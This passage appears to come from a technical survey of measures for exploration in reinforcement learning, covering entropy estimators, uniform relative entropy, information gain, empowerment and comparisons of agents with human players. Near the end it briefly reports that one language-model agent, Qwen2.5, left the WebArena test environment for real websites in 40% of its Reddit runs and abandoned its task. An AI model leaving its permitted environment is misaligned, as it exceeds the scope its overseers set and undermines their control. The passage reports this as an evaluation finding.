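Similarly, entropy computed from bins gives no information beyond coverage when the bins are so small that almost every observation falls in its own, because the visits then look evenly spread among the occupied bins. Yang and colleagues found this in a version of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft simulation with six continuous and two binary dimensions, when they used 50 intervals per continuous dimension.

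Coarser bins also hide differences in how points are spread within each bin. Yang and colleagues constructed two sets of points, each divided equally among the same nine bins. One set was packed tightly inside each bin and the other was spread out, yet both had a binned entropy of 2.20 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

Nearest-neighbour estimates do without bins. Around each observation, they measure the distance to the $k$-th closest other observation. Short distances mean that the agent's visits are crowded together, and long ones mean that they are spread out. Yang and colleagues used the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator,

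$$\hat H = d\,L_k + \log c_d + \psi(n) - \psi(k),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $n$ the number of observations and $L_k$ the logarithm of the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, averaged over all observations. The other terms are corrections: $\psi$ is the digamma function, a standard function close to a logarithm, and $c_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. This estimator separated the two sets of points, at −10.65 nats for the tightly packed set and −7.43 for the other.

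Entropy over continuous states can be negative, and it depends on the units. Recording position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every distance by 100 and adds about 4.6 nats per dimension, even if the agent behaves identically. If an agent stays perfectly still, the distances between its observations are zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The constant $c$ in APT's reward formula prevents this by keeping the number inside the logarithm above zero.

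*Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) uses this kind of estimator to compare methods. The researchers ran each policy in 64 fresh copies of the environment and kept the same number of observations from every run. They then rescaled all the observations with one shared mean and standard deviation, calculated from a pool with equally many states from every method and run. The paper assesses its new method mainly by how random the method's actions are, but the method did not consistently visit a wider spread of states than the standard algorithm SAC. Randomness in actions is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the spread of states.

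### Boxes, variances and distance from uniform

Two other measures work in many dimensions without any neighbour search. The bounding-box mean draws the smallest box around all the observations and averages the lengths of its sides. The nuclear norm adds up the variances of the coordinates:

$$X_{\mathrm{BBM}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big(\max_j s_i^{(j)} - \min_j s_i^{(j)}\Big), \qquad X_{\mathrm{NN}} = \operatorname{trace}(\mathbf{C}),$$

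where $s_i^{(j)}$ is coordinate $i$ of observation $j$ and $\mathbf{C}$ is the covariance matrix of the observations.

Both measures can give a high score to an agent that leaves most of the space empty. For example, a robot that spends half its time at each end of a corridor one unit long has a bounding box as long as the corridor, so it gets the maximum bounding-box score. Its nuclear norm, which here equals the variance, is 0.25, three times the score of about 0.083 for a robot that uses the whole corridor evenly.

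Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2020), in *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?*, proposed a measure that compares the agent's visits with a perfectly even spread. They assumed that each coordinate of the state has known lower and upper limits, and they took the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ over the resulting box as maximal exploration. Their uniform relative entropy is

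$$X_{\mathcal{U}\mathrm{rel}} = -\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\mathcal{U}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,Q)\big],$$

where $Q$ is the distribution of the agent's states. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,R)$ between two distributions with densities $p$ and $r$ is the average of $\log p(s) - \log r(s)$ over states drawn from $P$. The best possible score is zero, and a more negative score means a less even spread. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\mathcal{U})$ is the gap between the agent's entropy and the maximum. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,Q)$ adds a heavy penalty for regions the agent has neglected.

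With exact counts and base-2 logarithms, this penalty gives agent B a score of minus infinity on the 100-cell grid, because B never entered half the cells. Agent A scores about −8.7. If we add one imaginary visit to every cell before calculating, A scores about −7.1 and B about −2.0, so the order reverses. Hollenstein and colleagues avoid infinite scores because their density estimates never reach zero, but the ranking can still depend on how an estimator handles empty regions.

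They tried two estimators. The first calculates the density of visits from nearest-neighbour distances:

$$\hat q_k(x) = \frac{k}{n\,V_d\,R_k(x)^d},$$

where $R_k(x)$ is the distance from point $x$ to its $k$-th neighbour and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. This goes wrong near the limits of the state space. Part of the ball around a point beside a wall lies beyond the wall, where there can be no observations. The estimator still counts that volume, so it makes the region look emptier than it is. In 25 dimensions this affects almost everything: if we scatter points evenly in a 25-dimensional box, about 93% of them lie within 5% of the box's width from at least one wall.

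The other estimator, the nearest-neighbour ratio, mixes the agent's observations with points drawn from the uniform distribution. It then counts how many of each point's neighbours come from each set. Roughly equal proportions everywhere mean that the agent's visits are close to uniform. The same walls bound both sets, so they don't distort the ratio in the way they distort the first estimator.

### Testing the measures on artificial data

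In 2020, Hollenstein and colleagues tested the measures on four kinds of 25-dimensional synthetic data, repeating each test ten times. They knew roughly how a good measure should behave on each kind.

| Synthetic data | Expected result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An even cloud grows from 1% to 150% of the width of the space; points that would fall outside stay at the wall | Exploration rises until the cloud fills the space, then falls | Uniform relative entropy with the ratio estimator followed this pattern most closely; the other measures missed the fall |
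| One central cluster widens | Exploration rises towards uniform | Uniform relative entropy approached zero, as it should |
| Two clusters widen | Exploration rises towards uniform | The bounding box soon reached its maximum; the nuclear norm fell at one point |
| Two clusters of fixed width move apart | Exploration rises, levels off, then falls near the walls | The bounding box and nuclear norm missed the empty space between the clusters |

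The growing cloud resembles the states visited by an agent that overshoots and slides along the walls. Hollenstein and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for why the nuclear norm fell in the third test. It may have fallen because two tight clusters far apart have a larger variance than an even spread, so the variance can shrink as the clusters widen and merge. Bin counting was not useful in 25 dimensions.

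The choice of estimator mattered as much as the formula. The ratio estimator did better on the growing cloud because the walls distorted the density estimator's results. On the two separating clusters, the density estimator appeared to do better because the ratio estimator caps extreme values and had reached that cap. Two researchers could therefore both report "uniform relative entropy" for the same data and draw different conclusions if they used different estimators.

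In *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022) repeated the first and last tests with 5,000 points per dataset and chose the ratio estimator. They then used it on real training runs, where larger random disturbances to actions generally increased the agent's coverage.

The synthetic tests somewhat favour uniform relative entropy, since the expected results in the table assume that an even spread is ideal. The tests are still good evidence against the bounding box and the nuclear norm, which can miss a large empty region between two clusters that any reasonable definition of broad exploration would take into account.

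### What counts as a state

All these formulas depend on the state representation. Pratticò and colleagues tested ROVER in a U-shaped maze where the agent pushes a ball in one of four directions. The full state is the ball's position and velocity, $(x, y, v_x, v_y)$. For their coverage score, they divided the walkable area into cells and ignored velocity, so slow and fast passes through a cell count as the same visit.

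Including velocity could greatly change the scores. Suppose there were 100 position cells and 100 combinations of horizontal and vertical speed. A ball that crossed every cell with the same combination of speeds would cover 100% of positions but only 1% of full states. A ball that bounced around one corner at many different speeds could cover more full states while reaching only a few positions.

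The experiment also varied the agents' observations, giving some the position and velocity as numbers and others greyscale pictures. The researchers counted the same cells in both cases. They trained each method for 250,000 steps in nine runs from three starting positions, and then measured how much of the maze the final policy covered in 50 trajectories. The comparison included RND, a version of APT with ICM features, a method that learns distinguishable skills (CIC), and two methods that aim directly at a broad distribution of states (SMM and MAXENT).

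| Method | Coverage with pixel input | Coverage with state input |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| ROVER | 81.3% | 83.2% |
| CIC | 20.5% | 82.0% |
| APT with ICM features | 65.0% | 65.3% |
| SMM | 25.2% | 60.1% |
| RND | 23.6% | 47.7% |
| MAXENT | 17.5% | 19.9% |

CIC nearly matched ROVER with numerical state input but covered only about a quarter as much of the maze with pixels. ROVER was the only trained method with a higher average than the random agent with pixels, and its lead was modest compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points for ROVER and 12.2 for random. The evaluation counted positions and ignored velocity. This gave ROVER an advantage with state input, because its training objective did the same, while a method that rewards unusual velocities gets no credit for them.

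Pratticò and colleagues measured only what the final policy did, so the low scores don't mean that the other methods discovered little during training. In one of their gridworlds, several methods reached different rooms at different stages of training, but each saved policy tended to stay in one region. A method's combined training data could therefore have high coverage even though its final policy had low coverage.

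In maps of the training data from two environments, CIC and ROVER had reached similar areas, but CIC had spread its visits more evenly, while ROVER had spent more time near the start and in the corridors. Ranking the methods by the evenness of their training data could therefore favour CIC, even though ROVER ranks higher when their final policies are compared. Researchers need to state which period a coverage figure describes.

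Whether visited states are spread uniformly depends on the coordinates used to describe them. Yang and colleagues' pendulum environment represents the angle by its sine and cosine. If a pendulum spends equal time at every angle, the sine of its angle is above 0.87 or below −0.87 a third of the time, compared with about 13% if the sine were spread evenly between −1 and 1.

Images make the problem worse because almost every image differs from every other in at least one pixel. Yang and colleagues point out that counts are then nearly uniform and no longer a useful signal of novelty. State entropies computed from game images, such as those of Matusch and colleagues, also depend on which images are treated as the same.

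### Should an agent explore everything evenly?

Uniform coverage, which many researchers treat as the ideal, may be impossible. Pratticò and colleagues note that a uniform distribution can be undefined when the state space has no limits. Lunar Lander has this problem because the spacecraft can fly arbitrarily high, so Yang and colleagues had to choose a maximum height before they could calculate coverage. In ThreeRoom the limits are known, but the agent starts in the third room in only 5% of episodes and can't make up for this by walking there from another room. The environment therefore caps the agent's entropy, and a score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that it explored badly.

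The number of bins is another obstacle. Dividing each of a robot's 25 state dimensions in half creates 33.5 million bins. At ten new bins per second, visiting them all would take about 39 days, assuming the robot can physically enter every bin and never returns to one.

Finally, Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025) argue in *Behavioral Exploration* that covering a very large space may be "infeasible or, at the very least, extremely wasteful". For example, a robot looking for the right cup should try different cups rather than move its arm through every possible position, which would increase its coverage without helping it find the cup.

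Hollenstein and colleagues' 2022 experiments give this objection some support, although their agents were training on tasks with extrinsic rewards. Across six environments, the correlation between state coverage and task performance was −0.03. It was 0.87 in Mountain Car, where the car has to travel far from its starting point, and −0.88 in Reacher, where a simulated arm has to reach a target.

Wagenmaker and colleagues respond by measuring coverage only over the kinds of behaviour found in a set of demonstrations. Their basic measure represents each state $s$ by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and calculates

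$$\mathrm{cov}(h) = \frac{1}{\operatorname{tr}\big((\Lambda(h) + \lambda I)^{-1}\big)}, \qquad \Lambda(h) = \sum_{s \in h} \phi(s)\phi(s)^\top,$$

where $h$ is the agent's history, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. If every state has its own feature, this becomes

$$\mathrm{cov}(h) = \Big(\sum_s \frac{1}{N(s) + \lambda}\Big)^{-1},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. A first visit to a state raises the score much more than a hundredth visit. The restricted version keeps only those combinations of features that appear in the demonstrations with at least a chosen weight $\varepsilon$. With separate states, it simply leaves out the states the demonstrator rarely or never visited.

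One method trains a policy to imitate a demonstrator's actions, given a history of earlier states and the coverage those actions produced. When the policy runs, it receives its own history and a high coverage target. It then tends to choose behaviour that the demonstrator might have chosen but that the policy has not tried recently.

In one experiment, the agent controlled a simulated four-legged body in a maze. Most of the possible states are different arrangements of the legs, but the demonstrations contained mainly walking. Within 20,000 steps, the agent reached more blocks of the maze than any of the five comparison methods, including RND and ordinary imitation, and found hidden goals sooner. In another experiment, a real robot arm had five attempts to touch both of two objects. It succeeded roughly 40% more often than the comparison methods.

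These results show that demonstrations can direct exploration towards useful behaviour, but the researchers had to decide what counted as useful. They counted blocks in the maze rather than leg positions, and objects the arm touched rather than its paths through the air. They also had to choose the features, the demonstrations and the threshold. Hollenstein and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2020 that if we know roughly where a goal lies, we can replace the uniform distribution with one concentrated around it. They also suggested that for a robot arm we can measure the positions of the hand instead of all the joint angles.

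The choice of demonstrations can determine which agent ranks first. With $\lambda = 1$, the 100-cell agents score almost the same on the unrestricted measure: 0.020 for A and 0.019 for B. Suppose the demonstrator had visited only the 50 cells that B used, including A's favourite cell. When only those cells are counted, B scores 0.42 and A scores 0.04. If the demonstrator had visited only the other 50 cells, A would still score 0.04 but B would score 0.02.

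Demonstrations are a reasonable guide for an agent with a task because they show behaviour likely to solve it. When there is no task, they no longer provide that standard, and the agent may do things the demonstrators never did. If the demonstrators in our eight-room house had only walked from room to room, a measure restricted to their behaviour would give the builder no credit for anything it did with the blocks.

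## Do novelty, information gain and control pick out the same agent?

State entropy depends on where an agent has been, information gain on what it learned, and empowerment on the effect of its actions. In the main study comparing the three measures, by Matusch and colleagues, the same agent ranked first on state entropy and information gain in all four environments. A different agent ranked first on empowerment every time.

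### Information gain

To measure how much an agent could have learned, we need a way to represent its beliefs. Suppose it presses a switch, and a lamp either comes on or stays off. A Dirichlet distribution can represent the agent's belief about how likely each outcome is. It starts flat, with every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, and narrows as evidence comes in. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent keeps one distribution for each state-action pair and updates it by counting how often each next state has followed.

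Information gain is the entropy of these beliefs before the experience minus their entropy afterwards:

$$I = \sum_{x,a}\Big(H[\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1})] - H[\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1} + N_{xa})]\Big).$$

Here $N_{xa}$ lists how many times each next state followed action $a$ in state $x$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones representing the flat starting belief. Matusch and colleagues use this form and credit earlier work on exploration, including that of Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*. The entropy of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ is

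$$H[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)] = \ln B(\alpha) + (\alpha_0 - K)\,\psi(\alpha_0) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k - 1)\,\psi(\alpha_k),$$

where $K$ is the number of possible next states, $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters, $B$ is the multivariate beta function and $\psi$ is the digamma function.

If the lamp comes on every time, the first press gives 0.19 nats, the second 0.24 and the hundredth only about 0.01. But if the lamp comes on nine times and then stays off on the tenth press, the agent learns that the switch is less reliable than it seemed, yet its belief becomes wider, so the formula gives −0.44 nats for that press. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) instead measures how far the new belief diverges from the old one. That divergence is 0.38 nats for the same press and can never be negative. The two definitions have the same average over the outcomes the agent expects, but they can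 differ for any particular run.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that we can calculate a transition's information gain only after seeing the next state. An agent choosing its next action therefore has to use an expected value, but an observer with a complete record can calculate the actual gain.

### Realised empowerment and channel capacity

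Researchers use two versions of empowerment. Realised empowerment considers the actions the agent actually takes:

$$E = I(X'; A \mid X) = H(A \mid X) - H(A \mid X, X'),$$

where $X$ is the current state, $A$ the action and $X'$ the next state. The first term is the uncertainty about which action the agent will take in a given state. The second is the uncertainty that remains once we have seen the result. If seeing the result tells us exactly which action the agent took, the second term is zero.

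For example, if an agent uses four actions equally often and each one always leads to a different outcome, its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If all four actions lead to the same outcome, its empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if the next state is random and unrelated to the action, however many different states the agent sees. A button that selects one of 30 television channels at random therefore adds little empowerment. If the agent either presses the button or stands still, the next picture carries at most 1 bit of information about which it did.

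The other version is the channel capacity, which asks how much influence the agent could have if it chose its actions to make that influence as large as possible:

$$C(x) = \max_{p(a)} I(X'; A \mid X = x).$$

An agent that always takes the same one of the four actions has a realised empowerment of 0 bits but a channel capacity of 2 bits. Matusch and colleagues describe this as the difference between using many options and having them.

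*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives a case where this matters even for an agent that tries everything. The agent has 100 actions, and 99 of them have the same result. If it picks actions uniformly at random, the mutual information is less than 0.06 nats, because it rarely picks the one action with a different result. The capacity is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, which correctly matches the agent's two distinct choices. The gap can widen over longer action sequences. In another example from the paper, most long sequences end in a state the agent can't leave. Over five steps, random actions give the equivalent of only 1.14 distinct outcomes, while the capacity still corresponds to 2.

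In our eight-room house, the patroller divides its time evenly between the rooms, so its state entropy over rooms is 3 bits. But it always does the same thing at a given spot, so its realised empowerment is 0. The tester never leaves the workshop, so its state entropy over rooms is 0. If it presses ten switches equally often and each operates its own gadget, its realised empowerment is $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits. Its empowerment stays at that level even after it has nothing left to learn about the switches.

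An agent can therefore have high empowerment and explore very little. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, call empowerment a complement to curiosity measures because it is meant to identify states where an agent has influence once it knows what its actions do. By this measure, an agent that already has a lot of influence has no reason to look for anything new.

### One set of recordings, many measures

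To compare these measures without training a new agent to maximise each one, Matusch and colleagues recorded agents' behaviour first and computed the measures afterwards. They used seven types of agent: a no-op agent, which did nothing; an agent that acted at random; an agent trained on the game's score alone with PPO, a standard learning algorithm; and two versions each of ICM and RND agents, one trained with the score and one without.

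All seven agents played three Atari games, Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, for 100 million frames per game. The five agents other than the ICM agents also played a Minecraft task for 12 million frames. This made 26 agent-environment pairs and about 2.1 billion time steps.

The researchers shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels with four shades of grey so that images would repeat. They treated identical small images as the same state and counted how often each combination of image, action and next image occurred. They then calculated one value of each measure for an agent's entire training history.

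They also compared the agents with people, using the Jaccard index: the number of different images that both the agent and the people saw, divided by the number that either saw,

$$S = \frac{|X_{\mathrm{agent}} \cap X_{\mathrm{human}}|}{|X_{\mathrm{agent}} \cup X_{\mathrm{human}}|}.$$

An image counts once whether a player saw it for one frame or a million. The table shows the correlations across all 26 pairings.

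| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with game score |
|---|---|---|
| State entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Game score | 0.67 | 1.00 |

State entropy and information gain had a correlation of 0.95 with each other. Empowerment was less closely related to both, with correlations of 0.66 with entropy and 0.55 with information gain. Matusch and colleagues concluded that entropy and information gain measure much the same thing, that empowerment measures something different, and that all three reflect human behaviour better than they reflect the score. However, only entropy and information gain tracked human similarity better than the score did.

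### Which agent comes first?

Correlations summarise a whole set of agents, so identifying the agent that explored most broadly requires individual rankings. These rankings come from the study's table of raw values. "With score" means an agent's training reward included the game's score.

| Environment | Highest state entropy | Highest information gain | Highest empowerment | Highest human similarity |
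|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | ICM with score | ICM with score | Random | Tie: both ICM agents and RND without score |
| Seaquest | RND without score | RND without score | PPO | ICM with score |
| Montezuma's Revenge | RND without score | RND without score | ICM without score | RND with score |
| Minecraft | Random | Random | RND with score | RND without score |

In Montezuma's Revenge, which of the two RND agents ranked higher depended on the measure. The agent with access to the score scored about 20 times as much per step (4.24 against 0.22) and was more similar to the human players (0.0120 against 0.0081). The agent without the score had higher state entropy (8.44 against 7.49), almost twice the information gain and somewhat higher empowerment. The first agent may have kept repeating a high-scoring route that people also followed, which would explain why it had many images in common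 with them but concentrated its visits on a smaller part of the game.

In Breakout, the random agent had the highest realised empowerment because almost every action moves the paddle and the random agent uses all four actions in every situation. A skilled player often has only one good move, and choosing it consistently lowers $H(A \mid X)$, which is the upper limit on realised empowerment. Choosing it consistently would not lower channel capacity in this way. The random agent's lead was tiny, at 0.4039 against 0.4028 for ICM without the score.

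In Minecraft the random agent ranked first on entropy and information gain but had the lowest empowerment of the four agents that acted, at 0.077 against 0.344 for RND with the score. The image method alone could produce this low value, so it may not mean that the agent had little control. If the entropies are in nats, as the formula implies, the random agent's 16.23 is close to the maximum of about 16.30 for 12 million frames, so most of its images must have occurred only once. An image that occurs once has only one recorded action, which leaves no uncertainty about the action and makes the calculated empowerment zero, whatever the agent could actually do.

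The formula can also overestimate empowerment. Suppose an image occurs twice, the agent takes a different action each time, and two different images follow for reasons unrelated to the actions. The formula still gives $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of empowerment, because it can't distinguish control from coincidence with so few repeats.

Matusch and colleagues suspected that the random agent would have scored lower on information gain if similar scenes had counted as the same state. They suggested learning a representation with a neural network instead of shrinking the images.

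### Why entropy and information gain agree

Much of the 0.95 correlation reflects how the study calculated information gain rather than how agents explore. Matusch and colleagues recorded only whether each transition had occurred, instead of using the full counts in the Dirichlet formula, so repeats added nothing. More than 80% of the combinations of image and action in their data led to only one next image. They reasoned that the environments were therefore nearly deterministic, and that seeing a transition once was enough to learn it.

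With this change, and with a very large number of possible next images, the formula almost becomes a count of different transitions, each adding about 0.42 nats wherever it occurs. The published values are much smaller than these totals, evidently because the researchers rescaled them. An agent that sees many different images will usually see many different transitions between them, so it will tend to score well on both measures.

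Using the full counts reverses the result. The correlation of information gain with human similarity falls from 0.79 to −0.36, and its correlation with the game score falls from 0.49 to −0.44. This may be because the full formula can reward an agent for repeating itself. Suppose there are a million possible next images, all equally likely under the starting belief. After an agent has seen one result once, the belief still gives that result a probability of only about two in a million, so seeing it again is strong evidence. Ten different transitions, each from a different starting point, give about 4.2 nats in total, while the same transition ten times gives about 8.4.

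With the two-outcome lamp, the order is reversed. Pressing ten different switches once each gives 1.9 nats, while pressing one switch ten times gives 1.5. The number of outcomes the observer considers possible can therefore determine which agent appears to have learned more.

The researchers also tried the logarithm and the square root of the counts. Both gave a correlation of 0.84 with human similarity, slightly better than the version they chose, so they did not pick the version with the best result. But the measure's correlation can be 0.84 or −0.36 depending on how we treat repeats, so it is not yet a standard measure of learning. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, used the logarithm in a different game and found that information gain did not consistently track people's progress.

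### The agent that did nothing

Four of the 26 pairings come from the no-op agent, which scored zero or close to it on almost everything. Including it can create a high correlation between two measures that rank the other agents differently, because it scores far below the rest on both. We can recalculate the correlations from the published values without the no-op agent to see how much it affects them.

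| Environment | Entropy and information gain: all agents / without no-op | Entropy and empowerment: all agents / without no-op | Entropy and human similarity: all agents / without no-op |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.79 / −0.29 | 0.96 / 0.80 |
| Seaquest | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.46 / −0.81 | 0.89 / 0.62 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.91 / 0.96 | 0.86 / 0.43 | 0.83 / 0.05 |
| Minecraft | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.49 / −0.82 | 0.89 / values too coarsely rounded |

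Entropy still agrees with information gain in every environment, but its agreement with empowerment reverses in three of the four, where agents that visited a wider spread of images tended to have less empowerment. The link between entropy and human similarity weakens in Breakout and Seaquest and disappears in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minecraft, the agent most similar to people had the lowest entropy of the four agents that acted.

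These new correlations rest on only six agents per Atari game and four in Minecraft, so their exact values mean little. Matusch and colleagues likewise describe their own figures for individual environments as not statistically significant and useful only for exploratory analysis. Their pooled correlations are statistically significant, but the 26 pairings of agent and environment are not independent, because the same few algorithms appear in several environments. Including the no-op agent was reasonable, because a good measure should rank it last, but a measure can do that without correctly ranking the agents that do explore.

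### Similar to which humans?

The human Atari recordings show skilled play more than exploration. They come from *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), which recorded four amateur players who were already familiar with the games and had little left to discover about the rules. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, partly so that people could play as well as possible. In Breakout, a player reached the highest score the game allows.

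The Minecraft recordings come from *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019). Players on a public server chose a task and earned in-game currency in proportion to the reward they obtained. In the wood-collecting task that Matusch and colleagues used, players started in a forest with an axe. Matusch and colleagues were therefore comparing their agents with people who had an incentive to chop down trees. The dataset's free-play recordings would have been a better reference for exploration, because those players earned currency only for the time they spent playing.

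The Jaccard index is also skewed by the difference in how much the people and agents played. The human recordings contain about 250,000 frames per Atari game, while each agent played for 100 million. An agent that saw ten million different images could score at most 0.025, even if it had seen every image the people saw. Each new image that isn't in the human recordings lowers an agent's score, including images that people would have reached if they had played longer.

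In Minecraft, the agents that acted scored only 0.00003 or 0.00004. Given the number of frames, each agent had fewer than 600 different images in common with the people. A slightly different way of shrinking the images could easily change which agent ranks first.

Matusch and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which accounts for how often each image occurs. With this measure, game score had a correlation of only 0.26 with human similarity, compared with 0.77 for entropy, 0.67 for information gain and 0.66 for empowerment. This supports their claim that the score is a poor guide to humanlike behaviour. But the gap between information gain and empowerment almost disappears, so their order depends on how we define similarity.

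### What after-the-fact measurement still offers

These results are limited mostly by the images, the human recordings and the small number of agents, rather than by the method. If researchers train one agent to maximise entropy and another to maximise empowerment, a difference between them may come from the training algorithm, the settings or luck rather than their objectives. Applying both measures to the same recordings removes these explanations, and researchers can test a new measure without training new agents.

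It also allows other people to check the work. Matusch and colleagues published their dataset and code, so a researcher can replace the crude images with better ones, leave out an agent or add a measure. But the method can't show what an agent would do if we trained it to maximise one of these measures, because it might find a way to score highly that none of the recorded agents used.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) extend this approach to language-model agents in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, calculating realised empowerment from recorded runs. They measure how much an action reveals about a state a random number of steps later, rather than only about the next state. Counting fails with text because two sentences can describe the same situation in different words, so the researchers train neural networks to recognise which later observation belongs to which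 action. In a small grid world with varied wording, this reduced the typical error from 0.30 bits to 0.05.

Their agents had goals, so the results show how the measures relate to success rather than to free exploration. In τ-bench, a test in which agents use software tools to help customers, the rank correlation with reward was −0.71 for state entropy and 0.71 for empowerment. More capable models made fewer different tool calls, so the weaker models had higher entropy. But the correlations come from only six points, for three models in two settings. In the airline setting, empowerment rose with model size. In the retail setting, where every model failed almost all its tasks, empowerment fell with model size. The smaller models scored highly there because they invented invalid tool calls that produced a variety of error messages, so their actions did determine what happened next.

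Across 16 pairings of a model with a type of website in WebArena, a web-browsing test, the correlation with reward was 0.39 for empowerment and 0.16 for entropy. One model, Qwen2.5, had fairly high empowerment on a copy of Reddit despite doing poorly at its tasks. In 40% of its runs there, it left the test environment and went to real websites. Song and colleagues reasonably treat this as a case where empowerment fails to predict success, because the agent abandoned its task. Without a task, the same behaviour could have counted as broad exploration.

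## How does agents' exploration compare with that of adults and children?

The people in the Atari and Minecraft recordings had reasons to play well, so they are a doubtful standard for exploration. Lidayan and colleagues instead recorded adults and children who had no stated goal or visible score, then ran agents in the same game. The adults explored more than the agents trained on intrinsic rewards on every measure in the study.

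### Twenty minutes in Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft but simpler and faster. Each episode takes place on a new random map of 64 by 64 cells with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player has to find food and water, sleep somewhere safe and fight off zombies, and can gather materials and make tools from them. Hafner defined 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. Lidayan and colleagues lengthened the daylight and removed five of the most advanced actions, which did not fit on an ordinary game controller.

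The researchers recruited 51 children aged 6 to 12 at a museum in the San Francisco Bay Area and 24 adults on the Berkeley campus. The game was too hard for the youngest children, so the analysis includes only those aged 8 or over. It also excludes anyone who didn't finish an episode or whom onlookers interrupted too much. That left 26 children with a mean age of 9.4. The paper gives the adults' ages as 18 to 25 with a mean of 24.8, which is possible only if almost all of them were about 25. A short video showed participants what each button did but didn't mention any aim. They could play for up to 20 minutes and stop whenever they liked.

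The researchers trained three kinds of agent for one million steps each, with 13 runs per kind. APT's reward approximates state entropy. NovelD, which represents information gain in this study, rewards the agent for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory, using the RND error to distinguish the two. The third agent received an extrinsic reward of one point the first time it completed each achievement in an episode, and gained or lost 0.1 when its health rose or fell. A random baseline did nothing on 47.5% of steps, to match how often people acted. The trained agents received the contents of nearby cells as labels, so they didn't have to interpret pictures.

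People took about five steps a second, or roughly 6,000 in a full session. Each trained agent had more than 150 times as much practice in the game. For the comparison, Lidayan and colleagues used 25 episodes spread evenly over each agent's training, while each person played between 5 and 28.

### Reading breadth and depth off a tree

Some achievements in Crafter are independent, such as drinking water and collecting a sapling. Others depend on earlier ones. For example, a player needs wood to place a table, a table to make a wood pickaxe, and the pickaxe to collect stone. Hafner included the independent achievements to test breadth of exploration and the dependent ones to test depth. Lidayan and colleagues based five scores on this idea.

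| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mean Achievement | Average share of the achievements reached per episode |
| Map Coverage | Average share of the map visited per episode |
| Overall Achievement | Share of the achievements reached at least once in any episode |
| Overall Breadth | Share of the achievements reached, counting level by level and stopping after the first incomplete level |
| Overall Depth | Level of the deepest achievement reached, divided by the number of levels |

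A cut-down tree of ten achievements shows how Breadth and Depth work.

| Level | Achievements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Collect wood; collect a sapling; drink water; wake up after sleeping |
| 2 | Place a table; plant the sapling |
| 3 | Make a wood pickaxe; make a wood sword |
| 4 | Collect stone |
| 5 | Make a stone pickaxe |

Suppose a miner collects wood, places a table, makes a wood pickaxe, collects stone and makes a stone pickaxe. A forager completes all of level 1 and plants the sapling. Both have five of the ten achievements, so each has an Overall Achievement of 0.5. The miner reached level 5 of 5, so its Depth is 1, while the forager reached level 2, so its Depth is 0.4.

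The miner's Breadth count stops at level 1, which is incomplete, so it gets credit only for the wood and scores 0.1. The forager gets credit for four achievements on level 1 and one on level 2, and scores 0.5.

Breadth can jump when a player fills a small gap. If the miner also drinks, sleeps and collects a sapling, its Breadth rises to 0.5. Planting the sapling completes level 2, so the wood pickaxe on level 3 now counts and Breadth rises to 0.7. Making the sword then raises it to 1, because the stone and stone pickaxe the miner already had now count too.

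Skilled players do leave such gaps. Hafner recorded 100 games by five experts who knew the rules and had practised for up to several hours. They collected wood in every game but planted a sapling in only 24% of them, while an agent acting at random planted one in 45%. The later study measures breadth across all of a player's games, so skipping saplings in one game doesn't lower the score, but a player who skips them in every game loses credit for everything deeper in the tree.

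Hafner's own measure has no such cut-off. It combines the percentage of episodes $s_i$ in which an agent reaches each achievement:

$$S = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\Big) - 1.$$

Raising the success rate on one achievement from 0% to 1% adds 0.69 to the sum used to compute the score, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds only 0.05. An agent that tries many things occasionally can therefore outscore one that repeats a few reliably. In 2021 the human experts scored 50.5%, against 2.0% for RND without extrinsic reward and 1.6% for random actions. RND earned less of the game's ordinary reward than the random agent, at 0.7 late in training against 2.1. Over all of training, RND collected wood in twice as many episodes as the random agent, but it woke up from sleep, an easy achievement, in only 8% of episodes, against 94% for the random agent.

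### What the players reached

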